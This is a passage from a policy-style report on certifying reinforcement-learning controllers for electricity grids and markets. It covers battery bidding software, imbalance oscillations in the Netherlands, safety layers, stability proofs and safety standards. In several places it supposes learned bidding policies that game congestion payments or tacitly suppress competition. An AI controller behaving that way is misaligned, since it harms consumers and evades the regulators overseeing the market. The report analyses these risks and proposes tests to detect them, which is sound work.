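Eschenbaum estimated that λ was close to 1 in the evening peak when one provider ran between about 30% and 70% of the battery capacity near the clearing price. Below 30%, he found no effect. He also formed 500 comparison groups from batteries with different software, and none explained the bids as well as the real groups did. The effect was concentrated in bids submitted within 15 minutes of delivery, when forecasts are good, so bad forecasting is an unlikely explanation. He estimates the cost to consumers at about A$5.5 million a year, which is small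 for this market, though the number of batteries is growing quickly.

This is strong evidence of a pattern in real bids, but the orders do not reveal its cause. The software might optimise several customers' batteries together, or apply a shared assumption that happens to protect them, and it may not use RL at all. The orders also do not show that the owners knew. In a 2016 case about a travel booking system, the EU's Court of Justice held that companies could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice if they knew of a shared platform's limit on discounts and did nothing to distance themselves. A battery owner who has never seen how the software treats rivals is in a much better legal position.

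Surveillance can thus identify batteries whose bids sacrifice profit and rule out some innocent explanations. To learn why a policy made a bid, an investigator would need to replay the decision, as for an Australian rebid, using a saved copy of the policy and changing one input, such as the expected payment for relieving congestion. The records that Article 5a requires would be far more useful if they clearly included saved copies of the policy.

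### Tests before release

Before releasing a policy, a company could run several tests for learned manipulation in a simulator.

- **A market with a known answer.** *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) places an RL bidder against one rival that bids at cost, so that researchers can calculate the most profitable strategy and compare. An assessor could use the same market to measure how far the policy raises the price above the competitive level.
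- **A rival that cuts its price.** The assessor forces a simulated rival to bid competitively for a while. A policy that lowers its own bids at a loss and raises them again when the rival gives in deserves a closer look.
- **A payment that disappears.** The assessor removes the payment for congestion relief and compares the battery's schedules. If the policy stops buying energy it had no use for, it was probably gaming the payment.
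- **A market full of copies.** The assessor gives the same policy to a growing share of the simulated batteries, including shares above the 30% at which Eschenbaum found an effect.

These tests would detect crude strategies with little effort, but a pass would prove less than a pass in an inverter test. The result depends on the rivals used in the test, and the company doesn't have its real rivals' policies. Some of the behaviour may also arise only after release. A frozen policy without memory cannot punish a competitor for what it did in an earlier auction. But if the owner retrains the policy every month on recent prices, the next version may respond to what the competitor did last month. An assessor would have to test the retraining procedure over several simulated months, as well as the version about to go into service.

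Even imperfect tests would help regulators, because the results would record what the company knew. Without a duty to test, the owner of a battery that learned to game congestion payments can tell FERC that the strategy came as a surprise. If the owner had to run the disappearing-payment test and released a policy that failed it, FERC would have a much stronger case for recklessness.

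## Many controllers reacting to the same signal

Batteries can charge or discharge at the same time without collusion, because their controllers often react to the same published figure. Each controller may respond sensibly and pass every test, but if too many respond at once, they turn a surplus of power into a shortage and back again. Dutch grid operators have recorded such swings, although their records do not show how much of the equipment used learned policies.

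### Swings of a gigawatt in the Netherlands

In the Netherlands, a company may deliberately depart from its schedule when this reduces the national imbalance, and it earns the imbalance price for the difference. Engineers call this passive balancing. To make it possible, the system operator TenneT publishes how much reserve power it is using and at what price. A grid code amendment in the official gazette, Staatscourant (2022), made this a formal duty. TenneT's *Balance delta* page gives the figures as one-minute snapshots. They used to appear within a few minutes, soon enough for software to act on them in the same 15-minute settlement period.

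The arrangement saves money, since TenneT doesn't have to activate reserves for an imbalance that companies have already corrected. But as more solar farms, wind farms and batteries joined in, the corrections began to overshoot. Netbeheer Nederland, the association of Dutch grid operators, gave the evidence in a March 2025 letter to the energy regulator, ACM. Between 8 and 10 one morning, the national imbalance swung with an amplitude of 1,000 MW while four large grid users switched their power rapidly on and off. They switched at the same moments, so weather is an unlikely cause. The average swing within a quarter of an hour also grew, from about 40 MW in late 2023 to about 60 MW in the summer of 2024. The largest swings were big enough to affect the frequency of the whole European grid.

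Dutch pricing already included a deterrent. If TenneT has to activate reserves in both directions within one settlement period, a company that is short pays the higher price and a company with a surplus receives the lower one, so helping to balance the grid no longer pays. Doucet (2023) explains that this is meant to stop passive balancing from reversing the imbalance. On extreme days, this two-price state applied about 75% of the time, but the swings continued. An owner who responds in the third minute of a period can't know whether the imbalance will have reversed by the fifteenth minute.

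On 3 December 2024, TenneT temporarily lengthened the publication delay to five minutes. By February it saw some improvement, but the swings were still larger than it could comfortably manage. TenneT had also asked companies several times to change their output more slowly. Some replied that they would not slow down until the grid code required it, because their competitors might not. Their refusal was rational, since an owner who slows down alone loses revenue and barely affects the swings.

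### From one harmless controller to sixty

A simple model shows how this happens. Let x be the last published imbalance in megawatts, with a surplus counted as positive, and let d be the underlying disturbance, such as an unexpected rise in wind output. Each of N identical controllers offsets a share k of the published figure. By the next update the imbalance is

next x = d − Nkx.

The imbalance stays constant only at the equilibrium value x* = d / (1 + Nk). Subtracting x* from both sides gives

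next x − x* = −Nk (x − x*).

At each update, the deviation from equilibrium changes sign and its size is multiplied by Nk. It shrinks if Nk is below 1 and grows if Nk is above 1.

Suppose k is 0.02, so each controller responds to a 500 MW surplus by absorbing 10 MW, well within the ability of a 50 MW battery. Forty controllers give an Nk of 0.8, and sixty give 1.2. If the disturbance is a constant 500 MW, the imbalance develops like this:

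| Update | Imbalance with 40 controllers (MW) | Imbalance with 60 controllers (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 100 | −100 |
| 2 | 420 | 620 |
| 3 | 164 | −244 |
| 4 | 369 | 793 |
| 5 | 205 | −451 |

With 40 controllers, the imbalance settles at about 278 MW. By the second update, 60 controllers have made the imbalance larger than the original disturbance, and it keeps growing until the batteries reach full power or someone intervenes.

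An engineer who tested one of these controllers alone would find nothing wrong, because the imbalance would fall from 500 MW to 490 MW and stay there. The tipping point is at 50 controllers, but the fiftieth is identical to the first, so a regulator reading its test report would have no reason to reject it.

The model leaves out TenneT's reserves, which can add to the swings. Doucet points out that reserves ramp down with a delay, so after a reversal some are still pushing the wrong way while the opposite reserves start up. TenneT told the companies that the effect reinforces itself if the market responds faster than the reserves can. Real owners also respond more to prices than to megawatts, and they don't all respond equally.

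With learning controllers, k can change without anyone intending it. Suppose 40 owners buy the same policy, and one monthly retraining raises k from 0.02 to 0.03. Nk then rises from 0.8 to 1.2, and the grid becomes unstable even though no new battery has connected. Such an increase is likely if the simulator replays historical imbalances that do not react to the policy's actions, because the policy would then learn that a strong response is always profitable.

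Retraining on more recent data could help, because a policy might learn from the market's swings that the published figure is often out of date. But if every owner's policy became more cautious in the same month, the swings would stop, and the next month's data would make a strong response look profitable again.

### Delays and ramp limits

In the model, delaying the published figure by the same amount for everyone slows the swings but does not improve stability, because the tipping point stays at Nk = 1. TenneT's five-minute delay therefore had to work by making companies less willing to act on the figure, which lowers k or N. That may explain why it helped only a little.

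Random delays work better because they spread the response out. If the controllers split evenly across ten successive updates, only a tenth of the total response follows any one figure, and the tipping point moves from Nk = 1 to Nk = 10. With k = 0.02, this raises the tipping point from 50 controllers to 500.

Great Britain already requires random delays for car charging. The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require most new home and workplace charge points to wait a random time of up to ten minutes before they start charging or change power. The delay rule took effect in June 2022, and owners can override the delay. If 100,000 cars were due to start charging at 7 kW when a cheap tariff began at midnight, demand would jump by 700 MW at once. With the delays, it would rise by about 70 MW a minute, which reserves can follow much more easily.

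The regulations do not cover grid batteries, and a ten-minute delay would suit them badly. A battery that sells frequency response has to act within seconds, and one that earns the imbalance price would miss much of each settlement period. A random delay of a minute or two, applied only to responses to published market data, would cost the owner less.

Dutch grid operators chose a ramp limit instead. Under Netbeheer Nederland's proposal, a plant that responds to TenneT's published figures could change its output by at most 20% of its capacity per minute, or 100 MW per minute if its capacity is above 500 MW. Plants that can't limit their ramp speed would have to stop responding to the figures. TenneT chose 20% to match the minimum speed of its own reserves. Larger generators built since 2019 already had to be able to limit their ramp speed to 20% per minute, but no rule required their owners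 to switch the limit on, so a plant could pass its connection test and still ramp as fast as its equipment allowed.

ACM does not appear to have decided on the proposal, so the limit is not in force. ACM had earlier set a general limit of 20% per minute for storage between 1 and 50 MW, but withdrew it after an objection from Energie-Nederland, an association of energy companies. The grid operators had told ACM that the earlier limit was unnecessary. In Belgium, the system operator Elia is considering ramp restrictions for batteries, according to *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026).

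In Belgium, the settlement price applies to a battery's average power over each quarter of an hour, and the price is easiest to predict near the end of that period. An owner can therefore wait, then deliver the energy in a short burst. Delivering 50 MWh takes 200 MW over the full 15 minutes, but 1,000 MW over the last three. The owner is paid the same either way, but the burst puts much more strain on the grid.

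Energie-Nederland and the storage association Energy Storage NL agreed that the Dutch swings were a problem but advised against the limit. They argued that the limit would become ineffective as battery capacity grew, and the arithmetic supports this. The limit slows each plant's response but doesn't cap the total change. Under the limit, batteries with a combined capacity of 1,000 MW could still change their output by 200 MW a minute, or 1,000 MW in five minutes, which is about the size of the existing swings. With 5,000 MW of batteries, the same change would take one minute.

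They also doubted that anyone could enforce it. The limit would not apply when a company follows an operator's instruction or balances its own portfolio, and an outsider can't easily tell why a plant changed its output. Even the owner of the battery with a single policy might not know, because the published imbalance would be only one of its neural network's many inputs, and the network has no separate output for each reason to act. The owner would do better to apply the limit to every market-driven change, though this would lose some revenue. For a 50 MW battery, the limit would be 10 MW a minute, so going from full charging to full discharging would take ten minutes.

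### Licensing companies that control household load

Household equipment poses the same problem with far more devices. A company that controls 100,000 chargers or heat pumps can change electricity demand by hundreds of megawatts with one instruction, yet each device is too small to need a generation licence or a connection study.

The British government plans to license companies that control electricity load. The Energy Act 2023 allows ministers to make load control a licensed activity, and the energy department has consulted on how to do so, but no such licence appears to be in force. A licence would let Ofgem hold a company responsible for the combined behaviour of many devices, which no product standard can do. Its conditions could, for example, cap how quickly a company changes its total load or require it to stagger software updates across its customers.

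Licensing would not remove the problem, since ten licensed companies that follow the same price can still overshoot together, and it would not cover the owner of a single large battery. But the regulator would at least know who controls the load and could ask each company how strongly its software reacts. The Dutch participants' trade associations, by contrast, wrote that it was unclear which parties were contributing to the swings.

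### Simulating the system or improving the signal

In its 2026 call for evidence, the UK government asks what effective assurance looks like "at system-level, rather than for individual AI applications". It also asks how anyone can remain accountable when an outcome results from many small decisions, such as a local price anomaly that arises when hundreds of software agents respond to the same signal. It asks separately whether current market structures, including the intervals at which plants receive instructions, can support coordination at machine speed.

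One possible answer is to simulate the whole system before approving another controller. Only a test with many controllers can reveal a tipping point that depends on their number, and engineers have the tools to run one. In *Frequency stability analysis of Smart Balancing scenarios in Germany*, Schrade, Georgieva and Lens simulated the frequency of the entire continental European grid, with Germany in detail, to study what happens when companies react to published imbalance data. They varied the pricing rules and the type of data that the operator publishes. Their model treats the grid as a single point, which is reasonable for studying frequency, but it can't show whether a local line overloads.

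Approving each controller this way would be much harder. The operator would need a current copy of every policy, including those of competing companies. If 60 owners retrained monthly, the operator would receive 720 new versions a year, and each could change the result for the others. The simulation would also need to include human traders and conventional software that respond to the same data.

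Supporters of better price signals would rather change the signal all these controllers react to. They can point to Belgium, which adopted a single imbalance price in 2012. Under the old two-price system, companies that were helping in a severe imbalance often went back to their own schedules and made the imbalance worse. After the change, about 500 MW of small heat-and-power plants, many at greenhouses, began to follow the price and provided up to 200 MW of support in real time. Belgium combines this price with limits set by its grid operator, Elia, which admits only companies with physical plants to passive balancing and can order them back to their schedules.

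Withholding the data would not stop companies from reacting. Doucet describes "under-cover" balancing in Germany, where companies had no official real-time signal and predicted the imbalance from the operators' use of reserves. Tolstrup and colleagues found that companies respond even where the rules forbid it. TenneT would expect to buy more reserves if it stopped publishing the data, and large companies with good forecasts would gain an advantage over small ones.

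Fresher data might help, because companies could see the imbalance shrinking and stop in time. TenneT accepted that argument but declined to publish in real time, because a company could then push the imbalance in a direction that benefited it and harmed others. The concern is reasonable, and *Gaming Strategies in European Imbalance Settlement Mechanisms* (Karimi Madahi, Bruninx and colleagues, 2025) studies how companies with batteries could exploit these prices. Elia instead plans to publish price forecasts to guide companies' reactions and prevent oscillations. The forecasts would have to account for how companies respond to them, or the companies would overshoot again.

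CE Delft's *LS-netcongestie door kortetermijnmarktprikkels* (2025) warns that home batteries, cars and heat pumps that follow national imbalance prices can also raise the peaks on neighbourhood networks. *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing* (Nguyen, Van Der Holst and colleagues, 2025) proposes a price that also reflects local congestion. Controllers in different places would then face different prices, which might also spread out their responses.

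The case for price signals is stronger for routine approval, but the signals need system-wide simulation because a new price formula can change every controller's k on the same day. An operator changes its formula far less often than owners retrain their policies, so it could simulate each proposed formula or publication rule with a wide range of responses, without needing a copy of anyone's policy.

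The operator would still have to limit how strongly each plant responds. To keep Nk at or below 0.8 with 60 identical controllers, it would have to cap each controller's k at 0.8 / 60, or about 0.013. A tester could check this on one controller by feeding it false imbalance figures, much as grid code testers inject a false frequency. The check would have to be repeated after retraining. The operator could also estimate Nk by comparing the sizes of successive changes in the grid's imbalance. In the 40-controller example, each change is 80% as large as the one before. Real data would be noisier, but if that ratio approached 100%, TenneT could suspend publication until the swings died down. The Dutch grid operators are already investigating this option.

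## Certifying a safety layer instead of the learned policy

A few lines of fixed code could cap how strongly a battery responds to a published figure, whatever policy the battery runs. Many researchers would extend this idea to everything a learning controller does. Under their proposal, the certifier examines a safety layer, a simpler mechanism that checks each of the learned policy's actions and blocks or replaces the dangerous ones. Nobody then has to prove that the policy itself is safe.

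### Why the policy could stay untrusted

Tests used to approve a policy with 50 inputs leave millions of input combinations untried. A safety layer only has to check each command as the policy issues it. If retraining makes the policy behave badly in conditions that no test covered, the layer can catch the bad command.

The layer also stays the same when the policy changes. An owner who retrains every month would need one certificate a year instead of twelve, and could in principle let the policy learn in service. The supplier could keep its trading strategy secret, because the certifier would not need to examine it. Grids already work this way to some extent, since relays protect a line regardless of whether a dispatcher, a formula or a neural network overloaded it.

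ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, supports the idea. The report, reproduced in full in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), favors an architecture that can tolerate a failure over one that relies only on better AI. Its options include a conventional backup controller that takes over when a monitor detects trouble, and a supervisor that keeps the AI's output within safe limits.

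### Simulating each action first

For switching and dispatch, the layer can try out each action on a model of the grid:

1. The policy proposes an action, such as disconnecting a line.
2. The layer copies the latest measurements into the model and applies the action there.
3. It calculates the resulting flow on every line and the voltage at every node.
4. If everything is within limits, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the layer substitutes a fallback, often to do nothing.

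Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested such a layer in April. It looked one step ahead and blocked any action that would load a line above 98% of capacity. Malik combined it with an ordinary RL policy and with a two-level design, in which the policy chooses from a small set of abstract switching actions. In 20 simulated runs on a 14-bus grid, each starting with a forced line outage, the averages were as follows:

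| Controller | Steps survived (out of 200) | Peak line loading | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL policy alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| RL policy with layer | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with layer | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The safety layer tripled the ordinary policy's survival time, but lines still reached 114% of capacity. Blocking a bad action doesn't relieve a line that an outage has already overloaded. Loading improved most with the two-level policy, which rarely needed the layer. This weakens the claim that the policy's quality doesn't matter. The two-level design survived all 20 runs, but by the 3/n bound, that only rules out a failure rate above about 15%.

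Malik also moved the controllers to a larger grid without retraining them. Every version survived all 200 steps there, including the ordinary policy with no layer, so the test could not show that the layer prevents collapse. The paper also describes the larger grid as having 118 buses and 59 lines, although connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines. It still contains a drafting note about replacing the figures, and it calls the computing overhead "negligible" without giving a time.

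A check one step ahead can also miss harm that takes an hour to develop. The switching agent that Zetto and colleagues published in August looks further ahead. When a line is close to its limit, the agent simulates up to 250 possible action sequences to find the one that keeps the grid running longest. It achieved 98.43% survival on the 14-bus grid, compared with 91.80% for the best agent that reacted without such a search, and its results varied much less between scenarios. But it needed about 40 million training steps, while the other agent needed about 100,000.

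Zetto and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning alone is not sufficient, and suggested that the method's intelligence may come more from the search and the physics than from the learned policy. If so, a certifier should spend more time on the simulator. Computing time also limits where this method works. If one simulation took 20 milliseconds, 250 would take five seconds, which is fast enough for switching but far too slow to respond to a voltage dip.

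### Building a stability proof into the policy

Faster controllers need a guarantee that doesn't depend on simulating each action. One method uses a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from its target. The function is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If an engineer can prove that it keeps falling towards zero, the system will settle, however complicated the controller is.

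Let x be the difference between a voltage and its target, in percent, and let u be the controller's correction. Suppose that

next x = x − 0.5u

and take V = x² as the Lyapunov function. If u always lies between x and 3x, the next x lies between 0.5x and −0.5x, so V falls to a quarter of its value or less at every step. A deviation of 2% shrinks to at most 1%, then to at most 0.5%.

This proof uses only the range of the controller's output. A designer can guarantee that range by setting u = x(1 + 2s), where s comes from a neural network whose last layer keeps it between 0 and 1. The proof still holds however much retraining changes s within those limits.

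In November, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a more elaborate version in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, using imitation learning instead of RL. An optimisation program was given each disturbance in advance and calculated a good response, which a neural network learned to copy. The training algorithm alternated between improving the copy and satisfying a condition that guarantees a falling Lyapunov function. To show why a stability condition was necessary, they also trained a simpler linear controller without one. It kept the first dip in frequency within the limit, but then the frequency swung more and more widely.

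The neural network was tested on a simulated 33-node microgrid with two diesel generators and three wind turbines. When a sudden imbalance of 0.75 MW hit the grid, frequency fell to about 59.35 hertz without the controller and about 59.5 hertz with it. The limit was 59.5 hertz. In the comparison case, the wind turbines gave no deliberate support, so the test doesn't show whether the network would beat a conventional droop controller. Tests with three sizes of disturbance also provide little evidence about failure rates, and the paper gives no computing times.

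The proof is narrower than the word "guaranteed" in the title suggests. It shows that frequency will settle in a simplified linear model of the grid, but not that it will stay above 59.5 hertz before then, and in some simulated runs it fell slightly below that. Kamal and colleagues suggest training with a stricter limit to leave a margin. They also added a deadband that sets small control signals to zero, which the stability condition does not account for.

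### Verifying a trained network over a range of inputs

A neural network can pass tests at two points and fail between them. Formal verification addresses this problem by calculating bounds that hold for every input in a range.

Take a tiny network that turns a frequency drop x, in tenths of a hertz, into extra output in megawatts:

output = 5 × max(0, x) − 3 × max(0, x − 1)

The engineer wants to prove that the output stays between 3 and 9 MW whenever x is between 1 and 2. In that range, the first maximum lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output must lie between 5 × 1 − 3 × 1 = 2 and 5 × 2 − 3 × 0 = 10. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim. If the engineer splits the range at 1.5 and repeats the calculation, the bounds are 3.5 to 7.5 for the lower half and 4.5 to 8.5 for the upper half. Both fall within 3 to 9 MW, which proves the claim.

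The method is hard to scale because splitting each of the battery's 50 inputs just once would produce 2⁵⁰ pieces, or about a million billion. Practical tools split only where the bounds are too loose, but the work can still grow exponentially. Katz and colleagues demonstrated the method in 2017 on experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, and some of the proofs took hours. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis later adapted formal verification to networks that classify the state of a power grid as safe or unsafe. TR 5469 takes the cautious view that some formal proof is possible, but hardly for a whole AI system.

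An owner has to repeat the verification after each retraining, although software can do most of it. Somebody also has to choose which property to prove, and a proof that output stays between 3 and 9 MW is useless if the grid needs 12 MW.

### Assumptions that real grids have broken

All three methods replace trust in the policy with trust in something else.

| Assumption | Methods that rely on it | A case where it failed |
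|---|---|---|
| The grid model is correct | Simulation layer, stability proof | Brazil, 2023: plants gave far less voltage support than their models predicted |
| The measurements are correct | All three | Germany and Austria, 2019: a flow reading froze |
| The layer can act in time | Simulation layer | Great Britain, 2019: two sections of Hornsea shut down within 107 milliseconds |
| A safe action is available | Simulation layer, backup controllers | Chile, 2025: some emergency load cuts also disconnected generation |

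A proof of stability can be falsely reassuring if it relies on a wrong model. In the voltage example, suppose a line trips and the weakened grid becomes three times as sensitive, so that next x = x − 1.5u. A controller that applies u = 3x now turns a deviation of 2% into one of 7% in the opposite direction. The correction is still within the permitted range, so a safety layer that checked only that range would allow it.

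Using the same model for the safety layer and for training the policy is especially risky, because the layer will then approve actions that the policy learned from the model's errors. A separate model checked against recorded disturbances is a better choice.

The assumption that a safe action exists gets the least attention in the experiments. In Texas in 2021, operators could prevent a collapse only by cutting off customers, so a rule against harmful actions would have left them with no permitted action. A well-designed layer acts while good options remain. For example, a battery committed to supplying 50 MW for half an hour needs 25 MWh. If it holds only 10 MWh, no command can meet that commitment, so the layer should have blocked further sales when 25 MWh was left. TR 5469 makes the same point about systems with inertia, where a monitor must check that a safe state can still be reached.

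### The cost of blocking too much

A cautious safety layer can be expensive and even dangerous. Suppose the policy issues a command every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year, that one in 10,000 is unsafe, and that the layer wrongly blocks 1% of the safe ones. The layer will stop about ten unsafe commands a year and more than 1,000 safe ones. Staff who see a hundred false alarms for every real one will be tempted to loosen the limits or switch the layer off.

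A safety layer may also block commands that would have rescued the grid. Zetto and colleagues tried several ways of shortening their agent's list of actions. The agent learned fastest and most steadily when they removed only duplicates, leaving 203 actions, and did worse with stricter lists of 142 and 82. They think the stricter lists left out unusual configurations that the agent needed in severe congestion. Explicit safety constraints also made performance worse in RL2Grid.

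Blocking actions does add some margin. On Malik's larger grid, the two-level policy survived without the safety layer, but peak line loading fell from 98% to 87% with it. The layer blocked an average of 12.4 actions per run. Whether the added margin is worth 12 interventions in less than 17 hours depends on what the blocked actions would have achieved, which the averages don't show.

TR 5469 warns that simple output limits can make an AI component behave just like the limiter, which removes the reason for having the AI. The designers of the automatic ground-collision system on the F-16 fighter faced the same conflict between protection and interference. They ranked doing no harm and not impeding the pilot above preventing crashes, because pilots would not have accepted a system that kept interrupting them. A grid safety layer could likewise wait until the last moment at which its fallback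 still works, but it would have to estimate that moment accurately.

### What functional safety standards accept

IEC 61508 is better suited to a safety layer than to a learned policy. Engineers can measure the rates at which hardware wears out, but software fails because of design mistakes. The draft third edition of the software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), acknowledges that nobody can in general put a probability on such mistakes. A company that has followed all the requirements for specifying, designing, reviewing and testing the software may still claim that a safety function meets its target.

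A designer can do this for a few hundred lines of fixed code, starting from a written specification, but engineers don't derive a neural network's millions of parameters from one. Even for conventional systems, the lowest failure rate the draft allows anyone to claim for a single system is one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands, or one in a billion hours if the system works continuously or often.

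How often the safety layer intervenes determines which IEC 61508 target it must meet. The per-demand target applies to functions that equipment needs no more than once a year. A layer that had to correct the policy every month would have to meet the hourly target instead. If retraining made the policy worse, the layer might have to intervene more often, and the certifier's approval might then be based on the wrong target even though the layer's code hadn't changed.

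The draft leaves requirements for AI to outside guidance. Under the same title, BSI, the British standards body, sets out the scope of the general part, which uses the three classes of AI technology from TR 5469:

- Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards.
- Class II covers AI that needs additional methods, and the draft applies to it only in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.
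- Class III covers AI for which no known set of methods reduces the risk enough.

TR 5469 expects deep learning models to fall into class II or III. It also classifies AI by how it is used, and a safety layer could help most with this second classification. If separation and control of the AI's behaviour prevent it from influencing the safety function, existing standards suffice whatever its class. TR 5469 allows for learning in service only at this level of use.

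However, a safety layer does not automatically achieve that separation. If AI changes how often a safety system has to act, TR 5469 puts it in a stricter category, which has additional requirements and does not allow learning in service. Most policies behind a safety layer seem to belong in that category, since a bad policy triggers the layer more often than a good one. To claim full separation, the owner would have to show that the layer still works even if every command is bad.

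These rules are not yet final. The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still in force, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects the third in early 2027. TR 5469 sets no requirements, but TS 22440 will. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, its first part will cover conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI, which is what the researchers propose. The third part, which gives examples of application, was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

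### Aviation and medical devices

Aviation regulators normally expect a company to trace each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it, which is impossible for a trained network. To address this, the industry is writing a machine learning standard, ED-324, through SAE International and EUROCAE. In August 2025, the two bodies aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a separate analysis of what is missing for reinforcement learning due in June 2027.

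The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and that EASA will add reinforcement learning (RL) later. Aviation thus offers grid regulators little guidance on approving an RL policy, but more on certifying a safety layer instead. An ASTM standard for run-time assurance describes how to place a trusted monitor and a backup around an aircraft function that is too complex to certify by the usual methods.

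Medicine has a better answer to retraining. Since 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve specified future changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with three parts:

- a description of the changes it intends to make
- a protocol that covers the new data, the retraining method, the tests and pass marks, and how updates will reach users
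- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release each new version that complies with it without another application. An FDA reviewer can reject a vague promise to improve performance before anyone relies on it. The AI Act also exempts planned changes from a new assessment, but for grid software no outside body has to approve the plan.

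The FDA's method would only partly transfer to grids. Doctors can label a set of scans, and a tester can then count how many tumours a new version misses. A grid controller's actions rarely have a clear right answer, so a test set needs simulations, which depend on assumptions. A bad medical update also tends to harm patients one at a time, whereas hundreds of batteries with the same update may respond wrongly to the same fault.

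### What a layer could enforce on the battery

The layer's easiest task on the battery with a single policy is to enforce the inverter limit, P² + Q² ≤ 55². Suppose the policy commands 50 MW of active power and 40 megavars of reactive power. That would require 64 megavolt-amperes, which exceeds the limit of 55. The layer can keep the 50 MW and reduce reactive power to 23 megavars, or keep the 40 megavars and reduce active power to 38 MW. Both options protect the inverter, but the first reduces voltage support and the second reduces sales. A certifier should therefore check which command the layer issues when the local voltage is low, as well as whether the limit holds.

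Fixed code can also cap the rate of change, keep enough energy stored for promised reserves, and switch voltage control to a formula when the voltage leaves its permitted band. Frequency response is even simpler, because the layer has to calculate the right droop response to check the policy's, so it might as well send the result straight to the inverters. The policy would then only set targets for normal operation.

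Bidding has no equivalent of the 55 megavolt-ampere limit. A safety layer can reject a bid for more energy than the battery holds or at a price outside a set band, but an honest bid and a manipulative one can be identical. As in the Australian battery case, bids alone don't show why a battery held back energy, so a layer that checks only bids has to pass both or block both.

Evidence about manipulation has to come from testing the policy itself in simulated markets after each retraining. A designer could try to catch manipulation in the safety layer by giving it its own price forecast and blocking any bid that strays too far from the most profitable one, but the layer would contain a second bidding program whose forecasts someone would have to certify. It would also block honest owners' bids whenever their forecasts were better than the layer's.
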